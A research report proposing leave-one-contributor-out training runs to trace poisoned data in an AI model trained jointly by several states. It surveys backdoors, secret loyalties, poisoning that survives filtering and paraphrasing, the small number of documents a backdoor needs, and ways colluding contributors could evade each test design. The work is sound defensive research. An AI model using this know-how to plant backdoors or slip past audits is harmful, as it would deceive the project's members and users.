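# Leave-one-contributor-out training runs for detecting tampered data in a jointly trained AI model

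## What leave-one-contributor-out testing is and what it is meant to catch

Leave-one-contributor-out testing is a proposed way to check whether a party to a shared AI project has tampered with the training data it supplied. A language model learns its behaviour from a large body of text, and in a shared project several states each supply part of it. The testers train a set of smaller models, each on everything except one state's data, and compare them with a model of the same size trained on all the data. If a suspect behaviour fades only when one particular state's data are left out, that state's data are the likely cause.

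In this report, a contributor is a member state that supplies part of the training data, and that part is its contribution. The joint model is the large model that the project ultimately trains on all contributions. An ablation model is a smaller model trained with one contribution, or a chosen group of them, left out. The full-data model is the same size as the ablation models but is trained on every contribution, for comparison.

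### Why a contributor might tamper

Joint training by states has serious advocates. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, and suggests that it could bring otherwise adversarial countries into one project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a pilot training run by participating states, with security strong enough to resist state espionage. Such security keeps outsiders away from the computers but does little to stop a member from contributing tampered data.

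A contributor might tamper with the model to gain influence over everyone who relies on it. A state that subverted a widely used American model could gain geopolitical leverage with the United States largely unaware, according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, and the same reasoning applies to a joint model that several governments use. In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret modifications to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider nation-states the most likely attackers, but note that states are deterred by the diplomatic damage and possible retaliation they would face if caught. A test that can trace tampering to a particular contributor would strengthen that deterrent.

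A tampering contributor would probably send mostly good data, because it wants the others to adopt the model. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, studied this situation for groups of up to about twenty parties, such as banks or government agencies. In their example, several banks pool records to train a model that judges mortgage applications, and one bank tampers with its records to create a false link between a personal attribute and rejection. The other banks then turn away good customers, who may go to the dishonest bank. Checking the model's accuracy, comparing the parties' data and cross-validating each party's records helped somewhat but did not reliably expose the contamination. These classifiers were far smaller than language models, but the incentive to tamper is the same.

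### Three aims

The crudest aim of tampering is to lower the model's abilities. A state with its own national AI programme might fill its contribution with subtly wrong solutions to programming problems so that the joint model falls behind. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and consider it fairly easy to detect, because ordinary capability tests show the drop.

Subversion here means tampering that makes the model serve the attacker, and its mildest form is a general bias. A contributor might supply thousands of articles that favour its government, and the joint model would then show the same bias whenever politics came up. Evaluators can detect this bias by asking the model many political questions. They will find it harder to agree on what a neutral answer would be, and in a project with several members they also have to establish whose data caused the bias.

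The third aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a phrase, topic or situation. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software, and a military drone that malfunctions when it detects a certain visual marker. In a real case they cite from 2025, a lone security researcher gave users a way past the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. A poisoned document is any training document that someone has written or altered to plant a behaviour in this way.

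A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to covertly advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues) includes adversary states among the possible beneficiaries. Secret loyalties and backdoors differ in degree. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a spectrum from a fixed trigger with a fixed response to a loyalty that operates in many circumstances.

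### The test as a formula

Let U stand for any behaviour of a trained model that testers can put a number on, such as an exam score or the share of answers that take one country's side. The leave-one-out effect of contributor i is the change in that number when the project removes i's data and retrains:

$$\text{effect}_i = U(\text{all data}) - U(\text{all data without } i)$$

The testers measure the first term on the full-data model and the second on the ablation model that lacks contribution i. Both are small models used in place of the joint model, which would cost far too much to retrain once per member. Eight contributors require at least nine small runs. The sign of the effect depends on what U measures. Sabotaged data have a negative effect on an exam score because they make the model do worse, while a planted bias has a positive effect on the rate of biased answers.

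Suppose there are three contributors, A, B and C. B has filled its data with articles that take its side in a fishing dispute. C has planted a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain port. The percentages below are invented.

| Model trained on | Answers siding with B | Insecure code, ordinary requests | Insecure code, requests naming the port |
|---|---|---|---|
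| A, B and C | 62% | 4% | 71% |
| B and C (A left out) | 61% | 4% | 70% |
| A and C (B left out) | 35% | 5% | 72% |
| A and B (C left out) | 64% | 4% | 5% |

B's effect on the fishing question is 62 − 35, or 27 percentage points, compared with 1 for A and −2 for C. This suggests that B's data caused the lean, but it doesn't prove that B tampered with anything, since B's honest newspapers may take the same side. C's effect on insecure code is 66 points when the request names the port and zero when it does not, so testers who never mention the port will miss the backdoor. The remaining differences of a point or two may be due to chance, because each training run makes random choices, fixed by a number called the seed, and a new seed gives a slightly different model from the same data.

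The subtraction is standard. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of ways to trace a model's behaviour to its origins, describes leave-one-out removal as the typical standard for judging methods that infer the influence of training data. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, applied it to whole datasets under the name "leave-dataset-out". Using a language model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and eight pretraining datasets, they measured how removing each dataset changed the model's loss on toxic, biased and false text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. Their formula subtracts the loss with the dataset from the loss without it, which matches the formula above when U is minus the loss. The eight datasets were ordinary ones, with no attacker trying to hide anything.

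### Forerunners: from single emails to whole sources

Security researchers judged training data by its effect on the model well before large language models existed. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of a spam filter's training messages could make the filter useless. The attacker sent emails full of dictionary words, which the filter learned to treat as signs of spam, so it began to block legitimate mail.

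The Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) defence drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages, trained the spam filter with and without a suspect email, and counted how many more mistakes the filter made when the email was included. It repeated this five times for each suspect email and averaged the results. Each dictionary-attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while harmless spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those figures caught all the attack emails and flagged nothing else.

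RONI failed against a more focused attack meant to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Only that message was affected, so the damage might not show up in the validation set. Backdoors in language models create the same problem for testers who don't know the trigger.

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, describes the method closest to leave-one-contributor-out testing. The method groups training data by source, such as the sensor that recorded the data, and retrains the model with and without each group. Grouping makes the poison's effect easier to see and cuts the number of comparisons to one per source. In simulations with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the method brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on legitimate data, provided the defenders had enough trusted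 examples to test on.

They also showed that the test can mislead when a suspect source supplies some of the evaluation data. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training data appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because poisoned examples in the evaluation set still raised the corrupted model's score. When the researchers also removed the suspect source's examples from the evaluation set, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, exposing the source. A joint project would likewise need to keep each contributor's data out of the evaluation of that contributor. However, the method measured accuracy, which a well-made backdoor leaves unchanged, and it performed poorly once half or more of the devices were dishonest. It also assumed that sources act independently, so collusion remained an open problem.

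### Why retrain when one could read the data

Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, identify the computation needed for repeated retraining as the main drawback of this family of defences. Reading the contributions and deleting whatever looks wrong would take far less computation, and it works against careless attackers. The main reason to retrain anyway is that some poison is not visible in the text.

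The clearest evidence comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed one language model, the teacher, to write with a positive attitude towards a target, such as the United Kingdom, while answering everyday requests as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer that a long list of word patterns or an AI judge connected with the target. The remaining answers just looked brief. For instance, when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, the teacher replied "59°". The researchers then fine-tuned other models on these answers, which means they trained already finished models a little further. Most of these models began to name the target when asked about their favourite things. The effect carried across model families from different companies.

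The researchers then tried to clean the data. They gave an AI judge a full description of the attack and its target and had it filter the dataset. They also had another model paraphrase every answer. None of the main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned samples, and they flagged clean samples at about the same rate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 50% of the test questions after the researchers simply deleted a random tenth of the samples, compared with 56% after the judge's filtering and 44% after paraphrasing. The attack generally survived across eleven defences, though some weakened it, and a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for one of the four targets it was tested on. A backdoored version, in which mentions of Ronald Reagan made the models favour Catholicism, also survived filtering and paraphrasing.

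In a companion post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the same researchers admit that "we don't actually know what the poison is". The poison is not confined to samples related to the target, and it does not depend solely on the exact wording.

This is strong evidence that reading the data can fail to reveal tampering, and weaker evidence that a state could do the same to a joint model. All the experiments used fine-tuning, and in most of them every training sample was poisoned. The attack's strength depended on the percentage of samples that were poisoned, so honest contributions would dilute it. Draganov and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the poisoned percentage. They also did not formally test whether human readers notice anything that the automated filters miss.

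Poison can also be hidden in the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *Winter Soldier* reports that models trained from scratch learned secret responses to secret prompts when less than 0.005% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) were poisoned. Those responses appeared nowhere in the training text, so a search of the data for the planted behaviour would have found nothing.

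An ablation model never trains on the omitted contribution, so poisoned text in it cannot influence the model, even if nobody can identify which text is poisoned. The method requires reliable records of who supplied what, and it fails if another contributor's data contains the same poison.

Leave-one-contributor-out testing is a proposal that combines methods researchers have tested elsewhere, mostly on much smaller models and never on a model that states trained together. No multinational project is known to have tried or formally proposed it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research agenda that includes foreign powers among the possible attackers, recommends filtering, tamper-proof records of all training data, and audits of the finished model, but not retraining without one supplier's data.

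## Setting up the training runs and their controls

Suppose eight states, A to H, agree to train a joint model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of text. Each state supplies 32.5 billion tokens. State F has hidden 250 poisoned documents in its contribution, about 420,000 tokens in total, or 0.0013% of F's share. The other seven states are honest, and only F knows the trigger.

These figures come from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents,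 but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

A state is unlikely to tamper with training data just to make a model produce gibberish, but gibberish is easy to measure, and the experiments show how many documents an attacker needs at this scale. Frontier runs are far larger. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained its 501-billion-parameter Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, about ninety times as much text as in the example.

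### The nine runs

The basic test needs one full-data model and eight ablation models.

| Run | Contributors' text | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Full-data model | 260 billion tokens | 250 |
| Seven ablation models, leaving out A, B, C, D, E, G or H | 227.5 billion tokens each | 250 each |
| Ablation model leaving out F | 227.5 billion tokens | 0 |

If the backdoor forms in these smaller models, the eight trained on F's data will produce gibberish after the trigger, and the one trained without it will not.

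These runs require records like the ones Reflection kept for Beam. Before training, the company compiled all the pretraining text into a fixed file, in the exact order it would be used, and labelled each passage with its source document. A separate check confirmed the sources and proportions before the company committed any computing time. With a file like this, testers can remove F's passages and leave everything else in place.

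If A and F supply the same news article, a developer would normally keep one copy. If the project credits that copy to F, the run without F also loses A's article. The testers should therefore remove duplicates separately for each run, or record every state that supplied each document.

### How developers test one source at a time

AI developers already run similar comparisons to decide which data to use. Reflection did so for Beam's midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the final training for particular tasks. It briefly trained smaller models on text that came half from the mixture used in its previous large run and half from a new source, then looked at how the source affected training and the models' abilities.

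Reflection also made training deterministic, so that repeating a run would give the same result. When the loss suddenly jumped, engineers could trace the jump to a batch of text and inspect it. They found corrupted content, malformed formatting and excessive repetition, and built filters to catch more of the same. But they were looking for bad data rather than deliberate tampering, and a competent attacker would avoid such obvious faults.

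Other developers use variations on this method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters on another 40 billion tokens, 30% of which came from the dataset under test. The developers of the OLMo models use a shorter version called a microanneal. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports mixing roughly equal amounts of specialised and general text and getting results with under 10 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes adding a baseline. One model trains on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion from the web, while the baseline model trains on 10 billion from the web. The difference between their results shows what the source adds beyond the benefit of extra training.

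Testers looking for poison should use each contribution whole, so they can't directly copy these recipes, which rely on samples. Reflection also downsamples its sources when it tests pretraining data on smaller models. A sample is enough to judge the general quality of a source, but it may contain too little of the poison. A random 5 billion tokens from F's contribution would include only about 38 of the 250 poisoned documents. The Llama recipe would use 12 billion tokens of F's text, with about 92 poisoned documents, still fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

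### Run length and learning rate

Leaving out one state removes an eighth of the training text. The testers can accept the shorter run or replace it with 32.5 billion tokens of neutral text, meaning ordinary text from a source no contributor controls.

A shorter run is simpler, because the testers only have to remove data. But the ablation models then get less training than the full-data model and may be slightly worse at everything. This affects all eight equally, so it can't explain why one of them differs from the other seven, but it does make them harder to compare with the full-data model. Filling the gap solves this problem, and the filler can go exactly where F's passages were, so that the model reads everything else at the same point in training. The filler will have some influence of its own, so the testers should use the same filler in all eight runs.

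Repeating text from the remaining seven states would be a poor substitute, because leaving out an honest state would then strengthen the backdoor. In the run without A, for example, the model would train on F's poisoned documents about 286 times instead of 250.

The testers must also decide whether to adjust the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Developers usually raise it at the start of a run and then lower it towards zero. The best peak value depends on the length of the run. In Reflection's formula, if D is the number of training tokens and everything else stays the same,

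$$\text{peak learning rate} \propto D^{-0.32}$$

A run of 227.5 billion tokens would therefore call for a peak learning rate about 4% higher than a run of 260 billion. The correction is small, and keeping the original value avoids a second difference between the models. This matters because comparisons between small models can be sensitive to the learning rate.

Testers who choose the shorter run need to compress the learning-rate schedule to fit it. Beam's learning rate fell to 0.1% of its peak by the end of pretraining. If a run with the same kind of schedule stopped an eighth early, the rate would still be about 4% of its peak, and the model would be less finished than the one it is compared with. Testers who fill the gap instead can leave the peak learning rate and the schedule unchanged, which is another reason to prefer that option.

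### Starting from scratch or from a checkpoint

The testers could save computation by training one model part of the way, saving a copy (a checkpoint), and starting all nine runs from it. This is safe only if the checkpoint's training data excluded the contribution under test.

Suppose the project trains the shared model on all eight contributions and leaves out F only for the second half of training. If F's backdoor has already formed by then, leaving F out may not remove it. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a half-trained model from the open Pythia family, using a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German. The backdoor faded only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text. An ablation model might retain F's backdoor in the same way, which would make F look innocent.

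The same experiments support branching from a clean checkpoint. The half-trained model learned the backdoor readily, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their percentage of the data.

A clean checkpoint is hard to find when any state might be the attacker. The project could train one on outside text that it trusts. It could also train two checkpoints, one on data from states A to D and the other on data from E to H. To test F, it would start from the A-to-D checkpoint, continue training on E, G and H, and compare the result with a model that continued on all four. F's text would then come late in training, whereas the joint model is trained on it throughout, and this might change the text's influence. Training from scratch avoids this problem and is the better choice when the result could lead to an accusation against a state.

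### Leaving one out or adding one in

Developers usually test a data source by adding it to a base of familiar data. The testers could do the same by training one model on trusted text alone and eight others on trusted text plus one contribution each. These runs can be shorter and so use less compute. A run on equal parts trusted text and F's text would need 65 billion tokens to include everything F contributed, a quarter of the number in the full-data run.

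The two designs fail in different circumstances, as three ways of spreading the poison show.

| Where the poison is | Leaving one out | Adding one to a trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents in F | Backdoor disappears only without F | Backdoor appears only with F |
| The same 250 documents in both F and G | Backdoor survives every omission | Backdoor appears with F and with G |
| 125 documents in F and 125 in G | Backdoor may fade without F and without G | Backdoor may appear with neither |

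The last row is uncertain because 125 lies between the number of documents that failed and the number that worked. Colluding states could exploit either weakness if they knew which design the testers would use.

Leaving out one state's data is the better main test because the resulting models train on nearly the same data as the joint model. Adding one state's data to a small trusted base may miss planted behaviours that depend on abilities the model learns from other states' data. It is still a useful second check, especially when the joint model shows a suspicious behaviour that persists no matter which state's data is left out.

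### Repeating the runs with new seeds

The testers should repeat all nine runs with new seeds to measure chance differences between models. New seeds change each model's starting parameters and can also change the order of the text. Souly and colleagues used three seeds for each of their 24 main configurations. Reflection ignored changes of less than 5% in the computing power needed to reach a given loss, because seeds and sampling alone could produce differences of that size.

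Deterministic training ensures that the same seed and data give the same model, which helps engineers trace a fault. Measuring how much the result depends on the seed still requires runs with new seeds.

The clean training runs need repeating as well as the poisoned ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that operate a computer, and put clean models through the identical training process for comparison. The clean models never showed the planted behaviour, even when the trigger was present, and ordinary ability tests did not reveal which models were poisoned. The researchers trained most of the poisoned models with three seeds but each clean model only once. One run of each was enough for a behaviour that clean models never showed, but a subtle bias would require more clean runs, because clean models will show some of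 it too.

### Planting a harmless trigger

If the testers find no tampering, they need to know whether their procedure could have detected it. They can check by planting harmless triggers in copies of the contributions and seeing whether the runs trace each trigger to the right state. The documents containing these triggers must stay out of the joint model's own training data.

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) set a precedent in *Gaperon* by releasing the French-English models of that name with deliberate, harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The researchers scattered 25,600 samples of each trigger through 2 to 4 trillion tokens of pretraining text. In tests on 1,000 documents, the triggers worked between 89.6% and 99.3% of the time, and best in the largest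 model.

Gaperon shows that a model can learn a planted trigger even when the rest of its training text is very large. But each Gaperon trigger had about a hundred times as many samples as F has poisoned documents, so a procedure that catches those triggers might still miss F's.

A much smaller dose may not work. *Apertus* (2025) describes another open model family, to which the developers added a little artificial poison for research. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report that this poison was 50 conversations, repeated twice, meant to make the models reply in German. In their preliminary tests, the released Apertus models did not respond reliably to the trigger, and they suggest that there were too few examples. The testers should therefore confirm that the full-data model responds to a planted trigger before drawing any conclusion from the ablation models.

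The testers could plant a different trigger in each contribution and vary the dose, for example from 100 to 1,000 documents. Testing the full-data model would show which triggers work, and each ablation model should lose only the trigger planted in the missing contribution. This would show the smallest dose that the procedure can trace, without any extra runs. Gaperon is a precedent for two triggers in one model, but not for eight, so the testers would have to check that the triggers don't interfere with one another. They should not tell the people who compare the models what the triggers are, since those people won't know F's trigger either.

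The testers also need decoy phrases to check that a model is responding to the trigger and not just to strange text. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, made ten fake Latin triggers for each language, matching the real ones in length. Shuffling the words of the real trigger would not have produced good decoys, because a shuffled trigger can still work. When Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the three words of the French trigger, four of the five new orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked about 70% of the time.

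### Replacing a contribution with comparable text

Leaving out an honest state can also change a model greatly. Suppose D supplies nearly all of the project's Finnish text. An ablation model trained without D's data writes poor Finnish and often slips into English, so a search for unusual differences would flag D. Replacing D's data with neutral filler keeps the run at full length but does not restore the Finnish.

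The remedy is another run that replaces D's contribution with trusted text in the same languages, with similar subjects and proportions. If the model's Finnish recovers, the missing language explains the difference. If some other change remains, it came from something more specific in D's data, which might be tampering or an honest national point of view.

Replacement also guards against blaming one state for another's backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues examined Gaperon's attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. They compared the ten heads that mattered most for a trigger with the ten that mattered most for choosing the output language in ordinary text, and found that three to six heads were in both groups. The trigger evidently relied on language abilities the models had learned from ordinary data.

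If F had planted a trigger that made the joint model switch to Finnish, leaving out D might therefore disable it, and D would appear to have planted it. If the testers replaced D's Finnish text with other Finnish text, the backdoor should return, and only leaving out F would remove it. This confusion would probably be uncommon, because the German trigger in Gaperon worked well even though German made up less than 1% of the training text. The risk is greatest when one state supplies almost all the text in a language, so the testers should avoid such languages when they design their own triggers.

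The testers can probably find enough trusted text for widely used languages, although an attacker can edit public web pages too. For a small language, the state under suspicion may hold most of the existing text. The testers would then have to repeat a smaller replacement text, or accept that they can't fully separate the effect of losing the language from the effect of removing tampered data.

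## Choosing a model size at which the tampering still shows

Nine runs at the joint model's full size would take about nine times as much compute as the joint model itself, so the ablation models have to be much smaller. Developers normally train smaller models on less text. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. The joint model follows it, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, and a model with 600 million parameters would train on only 12 billion tokens. Reducing the amount of text affects the test very differently from reducing the number of parameters.

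### What small models predict about large ones

Small models predict fairly well how a change in training data affects a larger model's ordinary quality. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on each of ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four assembled by automatic selection, and measured their loss on six tests. Models with 57 million parameters used 1/175 as much computation as models with 760 million, yet the two sizes' losses were closely correlated. The correlation was consistently high on four tests and weaker on SQuAD (reading comprehension) and TriviaQA (trivia). On those two, models with 40 million parameters, which used 1/370 as much computation, predicted the large models' losses poorly.

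*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how often small models correctly predict which of two corpora will give better models at 1 billion parameters. It used 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Models with 150 million parameters predicted the better corpus correctly about 80% of the time. Results on some tests were far easier to predict than results on others, and extrapolating from several small sizes worked no better than using one.

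An error rate of one in five is high for a test that could lead to an accusation. Comparing contributors may also be harder than comparing the 25 corpora, many of which came from different sources or were filtered differently, because any two ablation models share six of their seven contributions.

A high overall correlation between the scores of small and large models can hide poor predictions on individual tasks. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, reanalysed the DataDecide results and found a correlation of 0.977 between the scores of models with 530 million and 1 billion parameters. But a correlation across many tasks can be high largely because some tasks are easier than others at every size. Viola calculated that, in the worst case, small models with the same correlation could favour the worst corpus on every task. This is a bound on what could happen and doesn't estimate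 how likely it is. Testers should therefore check how well small models predict each behaviour they care about, and not rely on the overall correlation alone.

The learning rate can also reverse a comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public web corpus and on a version with more of the repetition removed. The original corpus gave better results at one ordinary learning rate but worse results at a slightly higher one. They then compared 23 ways of preparing data, including six that each left one domain out of a standard corpus, which is close to leaving out a contributor. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, the rank correlation between their results and those of carefully tuned larger models was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92.

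Their explanation starts from a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on a validation text by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation text, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the training data push the model in a direction that helps on the validation text. The second term depends on the square of the learning rate, so it matters little when the rate is tiny. Ranking datasets by the first term alone tends to give the same order at different model sizes.

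Wang and colleagues recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This is sensible for measuring quality, but it could make a search for backdoors fail, because each poisoned document would change the model's parameters far less than in a normal run. As a result, 250 documents might no longer be enough to implant a backdoor. The experiments did not test this. The testers should therefore use an ordinary learning rate when they look for backdoors, and use the lower rate only for extra runs that look for sabotage.

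All of these studies measured loss or benchmark scores, which a backdoor can leave unchanged, as it did in the computer-agent experiments by Hu and colleagues. The results so far support using small models to detect sabotage, and perhaps a broad bias, but there is little evidence on whether small models can detect backdoors.

Even the damage from sabotage doesn't scale by a fixed factor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and compared each model with a clean one trained in the same way. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

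$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Both C and a grew with model size. A larger C means more damage, while a larger a means the damage shrinks faster as the poisoned share falls. A small model could therefore overstate or understate the harm to the joint model, depending on how much of the data is poisoned.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

The best evidence on backdoors and model size comes from Souly and colleagues, whose gibberish attack is the source of the numbers for state F. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, with three runs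 for each number of documents.

Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test for the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, though they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

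A larger model trains on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also learns more from each example, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. The backdoors appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The half-trained model described earlier showed the same pattern when the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. So did an 8-billion-parameter model when the researchers raised the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made them less effective. The researchers suspect that the attack works only if the model trains on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps. If so, scattering those examples through a contribution would help the attacker.

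### Why an even sample hides the poison

Suppose the testers follow the usual rule and train 600-million-parameter models on 12 billion tokens, drawn evenly from the project's 260 billion. If F planted k poisoned documents, the expected number in the sample is

$$k \times \frac{\text{tokens sampled}}{\text{tokens in total}} = 250 \times \frac{12}{260} \approx 11.5$$

The sample would rarely contain more than 20 of F's poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few in every run by Souly and colleagues. The backdoor would probably not form in the full-data model or any ablation model. All eight leave-one-out effects would then be close to zero, and F would look no different from the other contributors. To get 250 poisoned documents into the sample, F would have to plant more than 5,400, about 22 times as many as it needs to poison the joint model.

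Somewhat larger models don't solve the problem if they also train on samples of the data. A model with 2 billion parameters would normally train on 40 billion tokens, containing about 38 poisoned documents. A model with 7 billion parameters would train on 140 billion tokens, containing about 135 poisoned documents, which is between the number that failed and the number that worked.

The testers can therefore shrink the model, within limits, but they should not sample the data. A general bias spread over thousands of articles, though, would still be present in a sample of a twentieth of them.

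### Keeping every document

The testers can keep all of F's poison in a small run in two main ways. They can train the small model on all the data, or they can add one whole contribution to a small base of trusted text. In the comparison below, "usual amount" means 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model and training data | Tokens | Multiple of usual amount | F's poisoned documents | Support from Souly and colleagues |
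|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, even sample | 12 billion | 1 | about 11.5 | Backdoor very unlikely to form |
| 600 million, everything | 260 billion | 22 | 250 | Large extrapolation |
| 2 billion, everything | 260 billion | 6.5 | 250 | Smaller extrapolation |
| 7 billion, everything | 260 billion | 1.9 | 250 | Close to tested conditions |
| 2 billion, F plus equal trusted text | 65 billion | 1.6 | 250 | Within the tested range |

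Training a 600-million-parameter model on all the data takes only about a twenty-second of the joint model's computation per run. But the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used at that size was about 24 billion tokens, so applying their results to 260 billion is extrapolation. Their results show that a fixed number of tampered documents works when model and data grow together and when a small model gets twice its usual data, but not when a small model gets 22 times its usual data, which they didn't test.

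*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to worry about that step. The study inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, repeating each item up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, 8-billion-parameter models memorised less of this material when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. On the larger corpus, a 1-billion-parameter model memorised less than the 8-billion one and needed more copies before memorisation became measurable. That smaller model also had about 22 times its optimal amount of data, the same ratio as in the 600-million-parameter remedy.

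The two sets of results may be compatible. Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model along with the data, while Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size on corpora that differed fivefold in size. Recalling a biography is also harder than producing gibberish after a fixed phrase. Still, dilution evidently affects some of what a model can learn from its data.

More exposure doesn't always help a small model either. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). When the biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to climb only when their share exceeded roughly 30%. The threshold was lower for larger models.

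Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Training lowers the overall loss most by using capacity where each unit reduces the loss most. When biographies make up less than a certain share of the data, that means learning more of the web text instead. If this explanation is right, a small model could train on every poisoned document and still not learn the backdoor. But hundreds of thousands of biographies take up a lot of capacity, while a rule that links one trigger to gibberish takes up very little. The threshold for a simple backdoor is therefore probably much lower, though these experiments did not measure it.

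Testers can use the harmless triggers described earlier to check whether a model is large enough for a particular project. If the small full-data model doesn't respond to a similar gibberish trigger after training on 250 planted documents that contain it, they need a larger model before they start comparing contributors.

Adding F's whole contribution to an equal amount of trusted text avoids the long extrapolation. Souly and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter models on half to twice the usual amount of text, and the combined 65 billion tokens falls within that range. Each run would also take slightly less computation than training a 600-million-parameter model on everything. The design still has the weaknesses described earlier.

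If the project lacks enough trusted text, the testers could use a sample of the other seven states' contributions as the base. To test F, they would combine all of F's text with 32.5 billion tokens drawn evenly from the other states. If one of those states, rather than F, had planted 250 documents, only about 36 would reach the base, too few to form the gibberish backdoor. The same dilution that hides tampering in an even sample would help the testers here, but it would not protect them from an attacker who planted thousands of documents. No published experiment has tried this arrangement, so the testers would need planted triggers here too.

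### Behaviours that a small model may be too weak to show

Even a tiny model can produce gibberish if that is all an attack requires, but attacks that are more useful to the attacker may need abilities that the ablation models lack. For example, if F's backdoor makes the joint model insert a subtle security flaw into a large program, the flaw won't appear in a 600-million-parameter model that is unable to write the program.

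Hu and colleagues trained agents of three sizes, and their results illustrate how much size can matter. The agents were trained to download and run an attacker's script whenever a request included a file path containing the name "anthropic". All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The researchers ran each trained model 32 times on every test prompt and counted the prompts on which it issued the malicious command at least once.

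| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The danger looks much smaller in the smallest model than it is, but someone who knows the trigger can still detect it there. With about 1,000 test prompts, 13.1% is clearly different from the clean models' zero.

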